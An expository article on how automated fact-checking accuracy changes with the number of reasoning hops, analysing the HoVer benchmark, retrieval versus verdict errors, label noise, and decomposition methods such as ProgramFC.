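# Multi-hop claim verification: how model accuracy changes as the number of inference steps grows

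## What a multi-hop claim is and what accuracy should do as hops are added

Claim verification means deciding whether a body of evidence supports a statement. It is the last stage of automated fact-checking, and developers also use it to check what language models write. Some claims depend on a single fact, but a multi-hop claim requires the checker to combine several facts to reach a verdict.

*Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example claim "Both James Cameron and the director of Interstellar were born in Canada". Cameron was born in Kapuskasing, Ontario, so the first half is true. The second half doesn't name the director, so a checker must find out who directed *Interstellar* (Christopher Nolan) and then where he was born. Nolan was born in London, so the claim is false.

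Nolan is the bridge entity here. A bridge entity is a person, place or thing that a claim describes without naming, and that a checker must identify before checking the next fact. Each fact or inference step that goes into the verdict is a hop, and counting by facts, this claim has three. Pan and colleagues write the check as a four-line program. The first line verifies that Cameron was born in Canada. The second finds who directed the film and stores the name. The third verifies that the person with the stored name was born in Canada, and the fourth joins the two results with a logical "and".

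A checker can look up Cameron's birthplace at any point, because no other look-up uses the result, but must identify the director before looking up Nolan's birthplace. A mistake about Cameron's birthplace therefore doesn't affect the other look-ups, whereas a mistake about the director sends the next look-up to the wrong person. A checker who believed that Denis Villeneuve directed *Interstellar* would find that he was born in Quebec and call the claim true. A checker who credited Ridley Scott, who was born in England, would correctly call the claim false without having learned anything about Nolan, and a score based only on verdicts would count that as a success.

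Some claims consist only of dependent facts. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses the made-up claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The only content word that the passage about Alder shares with the claim is "France", so a search on the claim's own words may well miss it.

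The word "hop" has no settled meaning. A benchmark that counts facts gives the Acme claim and the Cameron claim the same number of hops, although an error spreads quite differently in the two. In *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022) point out that a hop is a move between documents in one dataset and a move between sections of a single document in another. They define multi-step reasoning strictly, requiring each intermediate conclusion to be a necessary premise for the next. The Acme claim meets this definition, but in the Cameron claim only the path through Nolan does. Hop counts from different benchmarks are therefore not on the same scale, and artificial rule worlds use yet another scale, proof depth, which counts successive rule applications.

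### Verdicts, evidence and scores

Most verification benchmarks use labels that go back to *FEVER*, a dataset of 185,445 claims that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built from Wikipedia. Annotators marked each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough information". The last two can be hard to tell apart. For example, if the claim was that Shakira is Canadian and the evidence was a sentence calling her a Colombian singer, annotators were supposed to choose "not enough information", because a person can hold two citizenships.

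Extra hops make it harder to tell a refuted claim from one with too little evidence, because a description may fit more than one thing. *HOVER* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie by an American director, when the evidence describes a 2010 film by an English director. The nationalities conflict, but Bale could have made another film that year. *HOVER* merges "refuted" and "not enough information" into a single label, "not supported", and many later benchmarks also use two labels.

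What the model has to work with matters as much as the labels. Pan and colleagues distinguish three settings:

- **Gold evidence:** the model receives exactly the passages that annotators marked as needed.
- **Open-book:** the system must find its own evidence in a large collection such as Wikipedia.
- **Closed-book:** the model gets no evidence and relies on what it learned in training.

A model can get the same claim wrong for different reasons in each setting. With gold evidence, an error suggests that the model misread the evidence or failed to combine it. An open-book error may mean only that a search missed a page, and a closed-book error may mean that the model never learned where Nolan was born. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points across models when gold evidence replaced retrieved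 evidence. The language models were versions of Llama 3.1, from 2024, so the size of this gap is not a guide to the strongest systems of late 2026.

Accuracy is the share of claims on which the model's verdict matches the label. With two possible verdicts, a coin toss scores 50% on average whatever the mix of labels, so the useful range of scores is 50% to 100%. FEVER's test set has three labels with equal numbers of claims, so random guessing scores a third on average.

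Many papers report macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For each verdict, precision is the share of claims given that verdict that deserved it, and recall is the share of claims deserving that verdict that were given it. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over the verdicts. Macro-F1 exposes models that do well on one verdict but poorly on another. Suppose 70 claims in 100 are true and a model answers "supported" every time. Its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 is 82% on supported claims and zero on the rest, so its macro-F1 is 41%. Usmanova and colleagues note that the two measures can differ by up to 20 points for the same model when labels are unbalanced. A macro-F1 from one paper therefore should not be plotted on the same curve as an accuracy from another. *ReflectFact* (2026) reports macro-F1 hop by hop to weigh supported and refuted claims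 together.

Two-way verdicts are easy to score because a program only has to compare two labels, but free-form answers are harder. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked flagship models from six laboratories questions about documents and graded the replies by whether they contained the expected answer. An audit then showed that several of the conclusions depended on the grader.

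A model can get the verdict right without making the inferences. Guessing gets half the verdicts right, and cues in the claim's wording may add more. Researchers measure the effect of wording with a claim-only baseline, a model that sees the claim but no evidence. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) showed that such models were competitive on FEVER with the best models that read the evidence. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a RoBERTa model (a small language model of the period) scored 79.1% from the claim alone and 92.2% with evidence, after the "not enough information" claims were removed. More than two thirds of its margin over chance therefore required no evidence. The wording gave away verdicts because of how people wrote the false claims, and any benchmark that makes false claims by altering true ones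 runs the same risk.

One remedy is to require systems to return evidence along with the verdict. When Thorne and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if the system also returned the right evidence sentences, their baseline system's accuracy fell from 50.9% to 31.9%.

### Why benchmarks came to sort claims by hops

FEVER contains some multi-hop claims. For example, checking the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA requires both the article on the riots, which places them in Los Angeles County, and the article on the county. But Thorne and colleagues asked writers for claims that each contained a single piece of information, drawn from the opening sections of popular pages. The claims average only 9.4 tokens (words or punctuation marks), and evidence came from more than one page in 12.15% of cases.

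A high overall score on such a collection is weak evidence that a model can combine facts from different articles. A model that gets 95% of the single-article claims right and picks one of three labels at random for the others would score about 87.5% overall. A model that is equally accurate on both kinds of claim would score 95%. The overall score alone wouldn't show that the difference of seven or eight points comes entirely from claims that require more than one article.

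Question-answering datasets that required two facts had a related weakness. Jiang and colleagues cite work showing that single-hop models did well on them because a word match or one hyperlink led straight to the answer. They concluded that a proper multi-hop item should include at least one document that a search on the claim's own words will not reliably find. They therefore built HoVer, whose claims need two, three or four Wikipedia articles, with names replaced by descriptions. Researchers can group these claims by hop count and measure how accuracy changes as hops are added. To interpret that change, they need to know what to expect from a model that makes ordinary errors at each step.

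### Two predictions

Suppose a claim has *n* hops and a model gets each one right with the same probability *p*, called the per-step reliability. If errors at different hops are independent, the model gets all *n* hops right with probability pⁿ.

Suppose the model reaches the correct verdict whenever every step succeeds, and otherwise guesses between two verdicts. Its accuracy is pⁿ plus half of the remainder:

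accuracy = pⁿ + (1 − pⁿ)/2 = (1 + pⁿ)/2

With p = 0.9, this gives 90.5% at two hops and 82.8% at four. Accuracy falls more slowly than the share of intact chains because a guess is right half the time when the chain breaks. At four hops, the chain has broken in 34% of cases, but only 17% of the verdicts are wrong. At seven hops, the chain is intact less than half the time, and accuracy is still about 74%.

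Solving the formula for per-step reliability gives p = (2A − 1)^(1/n), where *A* is the accuracy at *n* hops, so 75% accuracy at four hops implies p = 0.84. For strong models, the expected decline is hard to detect over a few hops. At p = 0.99, accuracy falls from 99.0% at two hops to 98.0% at four, and with a thousand claims in each group that difference is a little under twice its standard error. A very reliable model would therefore show nearly flat accuracy on a benchmark that stops at four hops, and that result would not establish how accurate it is at forty.

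The guessing model treats true and false claims alike, but real claims are less symmetrical. A conjunction such as "both A and B" is true only if every part is true. Suppose instead that a model judges each of *n* parts separately, gets each judgement right with probability *p*, and returns "supported" only if it has accepted every part. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes such a procedure, in which a claim, typically of two to four atomic facts, counts as supported only if all of them are.

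On a true claim the model must accept all the parts, so its accuracy is pⁿ. With p = 0.9 that is 81% at two parts and 65.6% at four. Now take a claim with exactly one false part. The model errs only if it accepts the false part, with probability 1 − p, and also accepts all the true ones, with probability pⁿ⁻¹. Its accuracy is therefore

1 − (1 − p)pⁿ⁻¹

which *rises* from 91% at two parts to 92.7% at four. The model has not become better at spotting the falsehood, which it still catches 90% of the time. A longer claim simply offers more true parts to reject by mistake, and each such mistake produces the right verdict for the wrong reason.

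With p = 0.9 throughout, the two models compare as follows. The last column assumes equal numbers of true and false claims.

| Hops or parts | Guessing model | Conjunction, true claims | Conjunction, one false part | Conjunction, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 90.5% | 81.0% | 91.0% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 86.5% | 72.9% | 91.9% | 82.4% |
| 4 | 82.8% | 65.6% | 92.7% | 79.2% |
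| 10 | 67.4% | 34.9% | 96.1% | 65.5% |

The two average curves have similar slopes, so the models are hard to tell apart on a benchmark that publishes only overall accuracy. Separate scores for true and false claims would distinguish them, because the guessing model declines equally on both, while the conjunction model answers "false" steadily more often as hops are added.

The system described in *Task-Oriented Automatic Fact-Checking with Frame-Semantics* (2025) showed some sign of that inclination, leaning towards "false" when checking political claims. The likely reason given is the same asymmetry, that one contradiction is enough to disprove a claim, while proving it requires support for every part.

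Other systems show the opposite tendency and accept claims that are only partly true. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a scientific claim that combined two correct statements about the gene variant APOE4 with an incorrect one about the degeneration of nerve cells. The checker accepted the combined claim but rejected the incorrect statement when given the three separately. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) mentions a similar recurring error, in which a model treats a composite claim as one unit and labels it supported on partial evidence. If true parts mask a false one, adding true parts should make false claims harder to detect, so accuracy on them should fall as hops are added rather than rise as the conjunction formula implies. Distinguishing these two patterns requires separate scores for true and false claims, and a benchmark with few false claims could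 miss the masking almost entirely.

Both formulas assume that steps are independent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same pⁿ and state that it assumes a constant success rate, independent steps and no correction of earlier mistakes. Not all of these assumptions held in their experiments. Models that answered directly became more likely to err when the preceding text contained their own earlier errors. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of intermediate steps before answering, did not show this effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gathers further evidence that one error raises the risk of the next, though much of it is observational and task difficulty may explain part of the pattern.

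Accuracy falls faster than pⁿ when an error at one step makes later errors more likely. Differences in per-step reliability between claims have the opposite effect. For example, if a model is perfect on half of the claims and 80% reliable per step on the others, its average per-step reliability is again 0.9. At four hops, however, it gets every step right 70.5% of the time, not 65.6%, because its failures are concentrated in the same claims. The two effects can cancel, so a measured curve may match the formula even when both are present.

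### What else changes with the hop count

Even if accuracy clearly departs from the predicted curve, reasoning may not be the cause. Claims with more hops also differ from claims with fewer hops in other ways, some of which result directly from how writers add a hop.

The most obvious change as hops are added is that claims get longer. Replacing "Christopher Nolan" with "the director of Interstellar" adds words along with the extra fact. In HoVer, the average claim grows from 19.0 tokens at two hops to 31.6 at four. The length of a thirty-word sentence is probably not a problem in itself for the leading models of 2026, but the sentence has more clauses to attach to the right noun, so a model can misread the claim before checking anything.

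Search also gets harder as hops are added. If a system finds each needed article with probability *r*, it finds all *n* of them with probability *r*ⁿ, the same formula as before but applied to search rather than inference. In practice the decline can be much steeper. The word-matching search in HoVer put every needed article among its top hundred results for 80% of two-hop claims but only 16% of four-hop claims. If every article were equally hard to find, the four-hop figure would have been 64%. The later articles are harder to find because the claim describes their subjects instead of naming them.

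Pavlíček and colleagues isolated the effect of search but did not break it down by hop count. They checked the same 293 claims with one nine-billion-parameter model, first against small stores of annotated evidence and then against full collections, and accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Sánchez compared stronger models by hop count in a small test where agents answered questions about invented financial documents. The agents received either only the documents they needed or the whole folder. With only the needed documents, all six flagship models of September 2026 answered every two-hop question correctly. With the full folder, the accuracy of Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro was 8 points lower at two hops and 19 points lower at five, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol lost nothing at two or five hops but 15 points at three. There were only seven five-hop questions, each run three times, so the pattern for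 any one model is tentative. The results do show that search can change how accuracy varies with hop count, and that the effect differs between models.

Label error is less visible because it looks exactly like model error. People who label a four-hop claim must complete all four hops themselves. If they mislabel 3% of two-hop claims and 8% of four-hop claims, a model that makes no mistakes will score 97% on the first set and 92% on the second, even though its inference is no worse. These rates are hypothetical, but errors on this scale do occur. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 items from fourteen verification benchmarks and found that 6.7% were mislabelled and a further 9.1% were ambiguous.

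Correcting the labels and dropping the ambiguous items raised the macro-F1 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, from 76 to 86. That gain is larger than the drop from two hops to four that either formula predicts at p = 0.9. The comparison makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because Seo and colleagues inspected only items on which at least one model had disagreed with the label. Still, researchers should check a sample of the four-hop labels before interpreting a five-point slope as a limit on reasoning.

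The balance of labels can also shift as hops are added. *Piecing It All Together* (2024) introduces MMCV, a benchmark of claims about text, images and tables. Its share of claims labeled "support" falls from 47.5% at two hops to 39.9% at four, so a model that always answered "refute" would appear to improve from 52.5% to 60.1% accuracy. The shift distorts better models' scores too. In the conjunction model with p = 0.9, overall accuracy falls by 4.4 points between two and four hops with MMCV's label shares, compared with 6.8 points with balanced labels.

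## HoVer: Wikipedia claims needing two, three or four articles

Jiang and colleagues split HoVer's 26,171 claims into 18,171 for training, 4,000 for development and 4,000 for testing. Researchers can score their own models on the development set, but the test labels are hidden. Each Wikipedia article that a claim needs counts as one hop, whether or not that article leads to the next one.

### From questions to two-hop claims

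The claims were adapted from questions in *HotpotQA*, for which Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) had online workers write about 113,000 questions that each needed two Wikipedia articles to answer. The researchers found suitable pairs of articles by following hyperlinks from one opening paragraph to another. One question asks when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. A reader has to identify Thom Yorke, the bridge entity, and then look up his birthday. Other questions compare two things from the same list, for example by asking whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams.

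A comparison question names both of its subjects, which makes the articles much easier to find. Yang and colleagues gave their 2018 model either ten paragraphs that included the right two or the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. On bridge-entity questions, its F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) was 59 with the ten paragraphs and 30 with all of Wikipedia. On comparisons, it fell only from 55 to 51. Of 100 questions they classified by hand, 42 needed a chain through a bridge entity, 27 were comparisons, and six could be answered from one article. If the same proportion of HoVer's two-hop claims needed only one article, about 6% of them would be one-hop claims.

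Jiang and colleagues took the 7,405 questions in HotpotQA's development set and another 5,000 from its training set. The development questions were hard because Yang and colleagues had excluded every question that their models answered with confidence. Workers then combined each question and its answer into a claim. For example, a question asked in what city the band behind the album *Telos* formed. The answer was Indianapolis, so the claim became "Telos was an album by a band formed in Indianapolis". Workers could not add or omit information, and Jiang and colleagues kept a claim if two of three other workers accepted it. Because the answers were correct, these two-hop claims were automatically labeled "supported".

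### Adding a third and a fourth article

To add a hop, a worker replaced a name in the claim with a description taken from another article. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a claim about the racing driver Patrick Carpentier. The two-hop version says that Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for the 2006 model year, in the NASCAR Sprint Cup Series. The article on the car gives the year, and the article on Carpentier says that he raced it.

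The three-hop version drops Carpentier's name and calls him the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season. A checker now also needs the article on that season, which names him. There are three four-hop versions, each of which replaces one more name:

| Hops | Name replaced | Description in its place | Article added | Shape | Articles to read in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | none | none | pair | 1 |
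| 3 | Patrick Carpentier | Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season | 1997 CART season | chain | 2 |
| 4 | Ford Fusion | the car Trevor Bayne drives | Trevor Bayne | chain | 2 |
| 4 | 1997 CART season | the season whose last round was the 1997 Marlboro 500 | 1997 Marlboro 500 | chain | 3 |
| 4 | NASCAR | the group that held an event at Saugus Speedway | Saugus Speedway | star | 2 |

In these shapes, each article is a point, and a line joins two points if one article links to the other. In the three-hop version, Carpentier's article is between the car's and the season's. Adding a fourth article at either end makes a longer chain, while attaching it to Carpentier's makes a star with his article at the centre. Carpentier's name was no longer in the claim, so workers built the star by replacing NASCAR, another name that his article links to.

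The last column of the table, which is not part of HoVer's annotation, counts how many articles a checker must read one after another because each names the next. In the Marlboro 500 version, the race leads to the season, the season to Carpentier, and Carpentier's article to the car he drove, so three articles come in a fixed order. In the other two four-hop versions, the longest such sequence is two. Someone checking the Saugus Speedway version can open the articles on the speedway, the season and the car immediately, but can open Carpentier's only after another article has named him.

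The sequences stay short because workers were instructed to include the title of the newly added article in the rewritten claim, unless that title contained the name being replaced. Each extension therefore hid one name but added another from which a search could start. HoVer's hop count is an upper limit on the number of dependent steps in a claim, and for this family of claims the true number is always smaller.

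### Making and labelling false claims

A claim written from a correct answer is true, so Jiang and colleagues had to alter claims to get false ones. Workers made some claims more specific, which usually took them beyond what the evidence supports. They made others more general, which leaves a true claim true, as when "1963" becomes "the 1960s". A program replaced names with others of the same type from articles that a search had returned for the claim. BERT, a language model, replaced ordinary words, because workers kept choosing from the same small vocabulary. Five hundred of the claims BERT altered passed review.

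Workers also negated claims by adding or removing a word such as "not" or by replacing a word with its opposite. Schuster and colleagues had already shown that models learn to treat a negation word as a sign of falsehood. Jiang and colleagues therefore kept only some of the negated two-hop claims, and 60% of the ones they kept have no negation word. They also did not let workers change the titles of the supporting articles, so that an altered claim would need the same evidence as the original.

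Five workers then read the evidence for each altered claim and each three-hop or four-hop claim, and chose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Jiang and colleagues kept a claim if at least three workers agreed. They discarded 2,222 claims on which the votes split two, two and one, so HoVer lacks some of the claims that people found hardest to judge.

Even after that filter, annotators couldn't reliably distinguish "refuted" from "not enough information". When another annotator labelled a sample of 100 claims, only 63% of the labels matched the majority's. One difficult claim placed two colleges in Pennsylvania, but the evidence put one in Illinois and the other in Vermont. Strictly speaking, refuting that claim requires geographical knowledge that the articles don't supply. Jiang and colleagues merged the two labels into "not supported", and agreement rose to 90%.

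The merger made the labels more reliable, but it also lets a system answer correctly without finding any of the evidence. Such a system can reasonably answer "not supported" every time, and it will be right half the time on a set with equal numbers of each label. The remaining 10% disagreement also makes scores above about 90% harder to interpret.

Some of HoVer's labels are hard to reconcile with each other. The article on Roger Yuan says he "appeared in" the film *Shanghai Noon*. A three-hop claim that he "starred in" it is labelled "not supported", but a related four-hop claim that he starred in both a Vietnamese film and *Shanghai Noon* is labelled "supported". Both claims describe *Shanghai Noon* instead of naming it. A model that interprets "starred" the same way in both claims must get one of them wrong. *FaithLens* (2025) mentions a cleaned set of HoVer labels, which follows the re-examination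 of verification benchmarks by Seo and colleagues.

### The steep fall is in search

Jiang and colleagues first tried to find the evidence with a keyword search that compares the words and two-word phrases in a claim with those in each article and gives more weight to rare ones. They counted how often it returned every needed article, using the supported claims in the development set:

| Articles returned | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
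|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 53.4% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| 25 | 66.2% | 24.9% | 6.8% |
| 100 | 80.0% | 39.2% | 15.6% |

If the search found each article independently, the top-100 results would imply that it found any given article 89% of the time for two-hop claims, 73% for three-hop claims and 63% for four-hop claims. Nothing in the phrase "Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season" matches the title of Carpentier's article.

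The rest of the 2020 system could not make up the loss. It passed only the top 20 articles to a BERT model, which kept at most five, and a second BERT model picked sentences from those. The first model kept exactly the right set of articles for about 1% of four-hop claims.

Within a year, a better search method removed most of the drop. *Baleen* (Khattab, Potts and Zaharia, 2021) searches in rounds and adds the useful sentences from each round to the next query. One example in the paper is the three-hop claim that the most valuable player (MVP) of a game umpired by Red Flaherty entered the Baseball Hall of Fame. The first round finds a sentence in Flaherty's article that lists the World Series of 1955, 1958, 1965 and 1970. With that sentence in the query, the second round finds the 1965 World Series and its MVP, Sandy Koufax. The third round finds Koufax's article, which confirms that he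 was elected to the Hall of Fame.

Baleen had every needed article in its top 100 for 97.7% of supported two-hop claims, 93.1% of three-hop claims and 85.1% of four-hop claims. The implied success rate per article falls from 99% to 96%, far less than with keyword search. Most of the original fall therefore came from searching only once, with the claim's own words.

Baleen's results by round also fit the short sequences in the Carpentier claims. It had picked out exactly the right sentences for 4.3% of four-hop claims after one round, 28.4% after two, 33.2% after three and 33.3% after four. If four-hop claims usually had four dependent steps, the fourth round should have helped much more. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a round returns 25 passages and can pick up several needed articles at once.

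Newer models also do much better at judging evidence than at searching for it. The best recent comparison, *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026), tested GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on ten tasks, only one of which was built from HoVer. Average F1 was 93% to 94% on small samples but at most 64.4% when the models had to find every matching document in a large collection.

### Verdicts with gold evidence barely fall

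To test judgement separately from search, Jiang and colleagues trained the small version of BERT, with 110 million parameters, on HoVer's claims and gave it the gold evidence. They trained another copy as a baseline given only the claims. People also judged a sample of 100 claims with the gold evidence and no time limit.

| Accuracy | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
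| BERT, gold evidence | 79.8% | 83.5% | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| BERT, claim only | 57.5% | 67.7% | 63.6% | 63.7% |
| Gain from evidence (points) | 22.3 | 15.8 | 15.0 | 17.5 |
| People, gold evidence | 92.6% | 88.4% | 87.2% | 90.0% |

BERT's accuracy differs by only 1.2 points between two-hop and four-hop claims. The development set has 1,126 two-hop claims and 1,039 four-hop claims, so a gap that small could easily be chance. The uncertainty is larger than it would be for that many unrelated claims, because many are variants of one another and a model that misclassifies one variant will probably misclassify the others. Zhang and colleagues traced the 22,171 claims with public labels to 7,624 questions, or about three claims per question.

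Jiang and colleagues wrote that the performance of existing models "degrades significantly" as hops are added. That is true of their search results but not of their verdict results. The flat verdict curve is also hard to reconcile with a model that checks one link after another. Under the guessing model, in which a checker guesses whenever a step fails, 79.8% accuracy at two hops implies a per-step reliability of 0.77, which predicts 73% at three hops and 68% at four. BERT scored more than ten points above the prediction at both three and four hops.

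The human scores look more like the curve the formula predicts. A per-step reliability of 0.92 gives 92.6% at two hops, 89.3% at three and 86.3% at four, all within about a point of what people scored. But this is weak evidence, because a hundred claims divided among three groups leaves about 33 in each, so one more mistake lowers a group's score by about three points. People who were equally accurate at every hop count and disagreed with one label in ten could easily have produced the same figures.

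These results don't describe current models. BERT was two years old in 2020, and it had to learn the task from HoVer's training claims. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) repeated the gold-evidence test with small models of the same generation and got similar results, with a macro-F1 of 80.8 for BERT and 83.4 for RoBERTa. BERT isn't known for multi-step inference, yet it did as well on four-hop claims as on two-hop ones, so its flat curve reflects the dataset as much as the model.

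### What the wording gives away

This is partly because BERT could often classify claims correctly without the evidence. At two hops, the claim-only baseline scores 7.5 points above chance, a quarter of the full model's 29.8-point margin. At three and four hops, its margin is about half the full model's.

Some of the altered claims show how that is possible. One true claim lists the other credits of the director of *Shanghai Noon* as *Showtime*, *Failure to Launch* and *Marmaduke*. The program replaced *Marmaduke* with Steve Jaggi, a person, in one altered version, and *Showtime* with the New York Times in another. A reader can tell without opening an article that neither belongs in a list of films. Other swaps, such as changing the American director to a Danish one, produce plausible sentences.

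The mix of labels can produce a similar pattern even if longer claims don't contain more giveaways. Suppose a model answers "supported" by default and spots a quarter of the false claims from their wording, at every hop count. Supported claims make up 46% of the development set's two-hop claims, 53% of its three-hop claims and 49% of its four-hop claims, so the model would score 59.7%, 64.6% and 61.9%, peaking at three hops as the real baseline does. The real scores vary about twice as much, so the wording probably differs somewhat between the groups, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

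The gain from evidence drops from 22.3 points to 15.0, but the claim-only baseline also leaves less room for improvement on the longer claims. With evidence, BERT makes 52% fewer errors than the baseline at two hops, 49% fewer at three and 41% fewer at four. This is the strongest sign in HoVer's original verdict scores that BERT made less use of the evidence as hops were added. The decline is much gentler than the one in search, and most of it comes between three and four hops.

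Atanasova and colleagues tested for the same weakness by taking models trained to verify claims with evidence and giving them claims without any, so that the correct response was always that the information was insufficient. On claims from HoVer, BERT failed to give that response 36% of the time, RoBERTa 23% and ALBERT, another small model, 14%. On FEVER, the failure rate was below 4%. The test used only claims that all three models had judged correctly with full evidence, so the rates don't carry over to HoVer as a whole. The results do show that BERT could call a HoVer claim supported without having read any supporting evidence. Knowledge from its earlier training may account for some of those answers.

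Claim length could have offered another shortcut, since claims average 19.0 tokens at two hops, 24.2 at three and 31.6 at four. Workers also had to write the extended claims as at least two sentences, whereas two-hop claims started out as one. A model can therefore make a good guess at the hop count without understanding the claim.

In the training set, the share of claims labeled "supported" falls from 72% at two hops to 54% at three and 41% at four. The imbalance comes from how Jiang and colleagues built the dataset, since every accepted two-hop claim started out as "supported" before anyone altered it. A model could learn to accept short claims and reject long ones. Answering "supported" at two and three hops and "not supported" at four would be right for 63.5% of the training claims.

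On the development set, the same rule is right 50.4% of the time, about the same as chance, so BERT can't have reached its score by guessing from length. Guessing that way may have lowered its score. A model that has learned to favour "supported" on short claims will wrongly accept some false two-hop claims, and most of the two-hop claims are false. That would lower the two-hop score and could hide a real fall between two hops and four. Longer claims are also easier to misread, which has the opposite effect because it lowers accuracy on claims with more hops.

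Measuring accuracy separately on true and false claims would help distinguish these effects. A bias towards "supported" at two hops would produce high accuracy on true claims and low accuracy on false ones. Jiang and colleagues published a single accuracy figure for each hop count, so we can't tell from the original results how much of the flat curve is real.

### Scoring the evidence and the verdict together

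A system can reach the right verdict for poor reasons, so Jiang and colleagues also introduced the HoVer Score. A system earns credit for a claim only if its verdict is correct and it returns at least one annotated sentence from every supporting article. It can't pass by submitting large amounts of text, because only the first *k* + 1 articles count for a claim with *k* hops, and only the top two sentences from each, according to UNC Chapel Hill and Verisk Analytics' *What is HoVer?*, the benchmark's official site.

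Models score far lower when they must also supply the evidence. When Jiang and colleagues trained BERT on evidence from their own search, it judged 73.7% of development claims correctly, but its HoVer Score was only 14.5%, because four in five of its correct verdicts came without the full set of evidence. A version trained on gold evidence got fewer verdicts right (67.6%) but had a slightly higher HoVer Score (14.9%). Its HoVer Score on the hidden test set was 15.3%, which made it the best system of 2020. People who searched for their own evidence got 88% of verdicts right, and their HoVer Score was 81%, only seven points lower.

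Baleen raised the test score to 57.5% in May 2021. Its verdict accuracy on the development set was 84.5%, higher than BERT's accuracy with gold evidence. Baleen also used a larger model for its verdicts, so better search doesn't explain all of that improvement.

The HoVer Score can also be too strict. Flaherty umpired the World Series in both 1965 and 1970, and the 1970 MVP, Brooks Robinson, is also in the Hall of Fame. A system that used the 1970 series to prove the claim about Flaherty would get no credit, because the annotated evidence relies on Koufax. For a false claim, one contradiction can be enough to reject it, but the score still requires a sentence from every article, including those irrelevant to the error.

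Requiring an exact match with the annotated sentences would have been even harsher. People picked exactly the annotated set for 75% of two-hop claims but only 42% of four-hop claims, even though their choices overlapped heavily with the annotations at every hop count. The HoVer Score avoids most of that penalty by accepting one sentence per article. For systems like the 2020 baseline, it still mainly measures search, because the keyword stage had usually missed a needed article before any model read the evidence.

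## Language models on HoVer: whole claims against claims split into steps

BERT's accuracy on HoVer barely changed between two hops and four, but Jiang and colleagues had trained it on thousands of the benchmark's own claims. Most later systems use larger language models that receive only instructions or a few examples, and their scores fall as the hop count rises. Researchers have tried to limit the fall through decomposition, splitting a claim into smaller questions or claims and checking them one at a time.

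### ProgramFC turns a claim into a program

In ProgramFC, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, one model splits the claim and another checks the pieces. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, uses 20 example claims with matching programs to write a program for a new claim. Each line of the program calls one of three functions. Question returns the answer to a question, Verify returns true or false for a simple statement, and Predict combines earlier results using "and", "or" and "not". FLAN-T5, a Google language model from 2022, runs Question and Verify.

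The four-line program for the claim about James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* uses these calls:

| Line | Call | Input when the line runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify | Cameron's birthplace is in Canada | true |
| 2 | Question | Who directed *Interstellar*? | Christopher Nolan |
| 3 | Verify | Christopher Nolan's birthplace is in Canada | false |
| 4 | Predict | true and false | false |

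Codex writes the third line before the director's name is known, so it uses a placeholder. When the program runs, an interpreter replaces the placeholder with the answer from the second line, and FLAN-T5 receives a plain sentence about Nolan.

Codex's output is partly random, so Pan and colleagues use it to generate five programs for each claim and take the majority verdict. Voting can correct for one badly written program, but it helps less when FLAN-T5 misreads a passage, because the same FLAN-T5 executes all five programs. Voting raised scores by 1.5% on average, but at four hops in the open-book setting it lowered the macro-F1 from 59.2 to 57.7.

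The main results, from 2023, are now history:

| Macro-F1 | Gold, 2 hops | Gold, 3 hops | Gold, 4 hops | Open-book, 2 hops | Open-book, 3 hops | Open-book, 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramFC, five programs | 75.65 | 68.48 | 66.75 | 70.30 | 63.43 | 57.74 |
| FLAN-T5, whole claim | 73.69 | 65.66 | 58.08 | 69.02 | 60.23 | 55.42 |
| DeBERTaV3-NLI, whole claim | 77.22 | 65.98 | 60.49 | 68.72 | 60.76 | 56.00 |

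All three systems had only 20 HoVer examples to learn from. DeBERTaV3-NLI is a small language model trained on 885,242 examples from FEVER and four datasets of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. With gold evidence, it beat ProgramFC at two hops but scored six points lower at four hops.

The comparison with FLAN-T5 is more informative because the same model reads the evidence in both cases. With gold evidence, splitting the claim added 2.0 points at two hops, 2.8 at three and 8.7 at four. In the open-book setting the gain was at most 3.2 points, even though splitting also improved the search. ProgramFC can search for Nolan by name once it has identified him, and at four hops its searches improved recall of the needed paragraphs by 37.1%.

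Pan and colleagues also examined 100 of ProgramFC's wrong verdicts at each hop count. The program was faulty in 29% of the two-hop errors and 77% of the four-hop errors. In the other 71% of two-hop errors, the program was correct and the mistake came from FLAN-T5. If macro-F1 roughly equals accuracy, ProgramFC reached a wrong verdict with a faulty program on about 7% of all two-hop claims and 26% of all four-hop claims.

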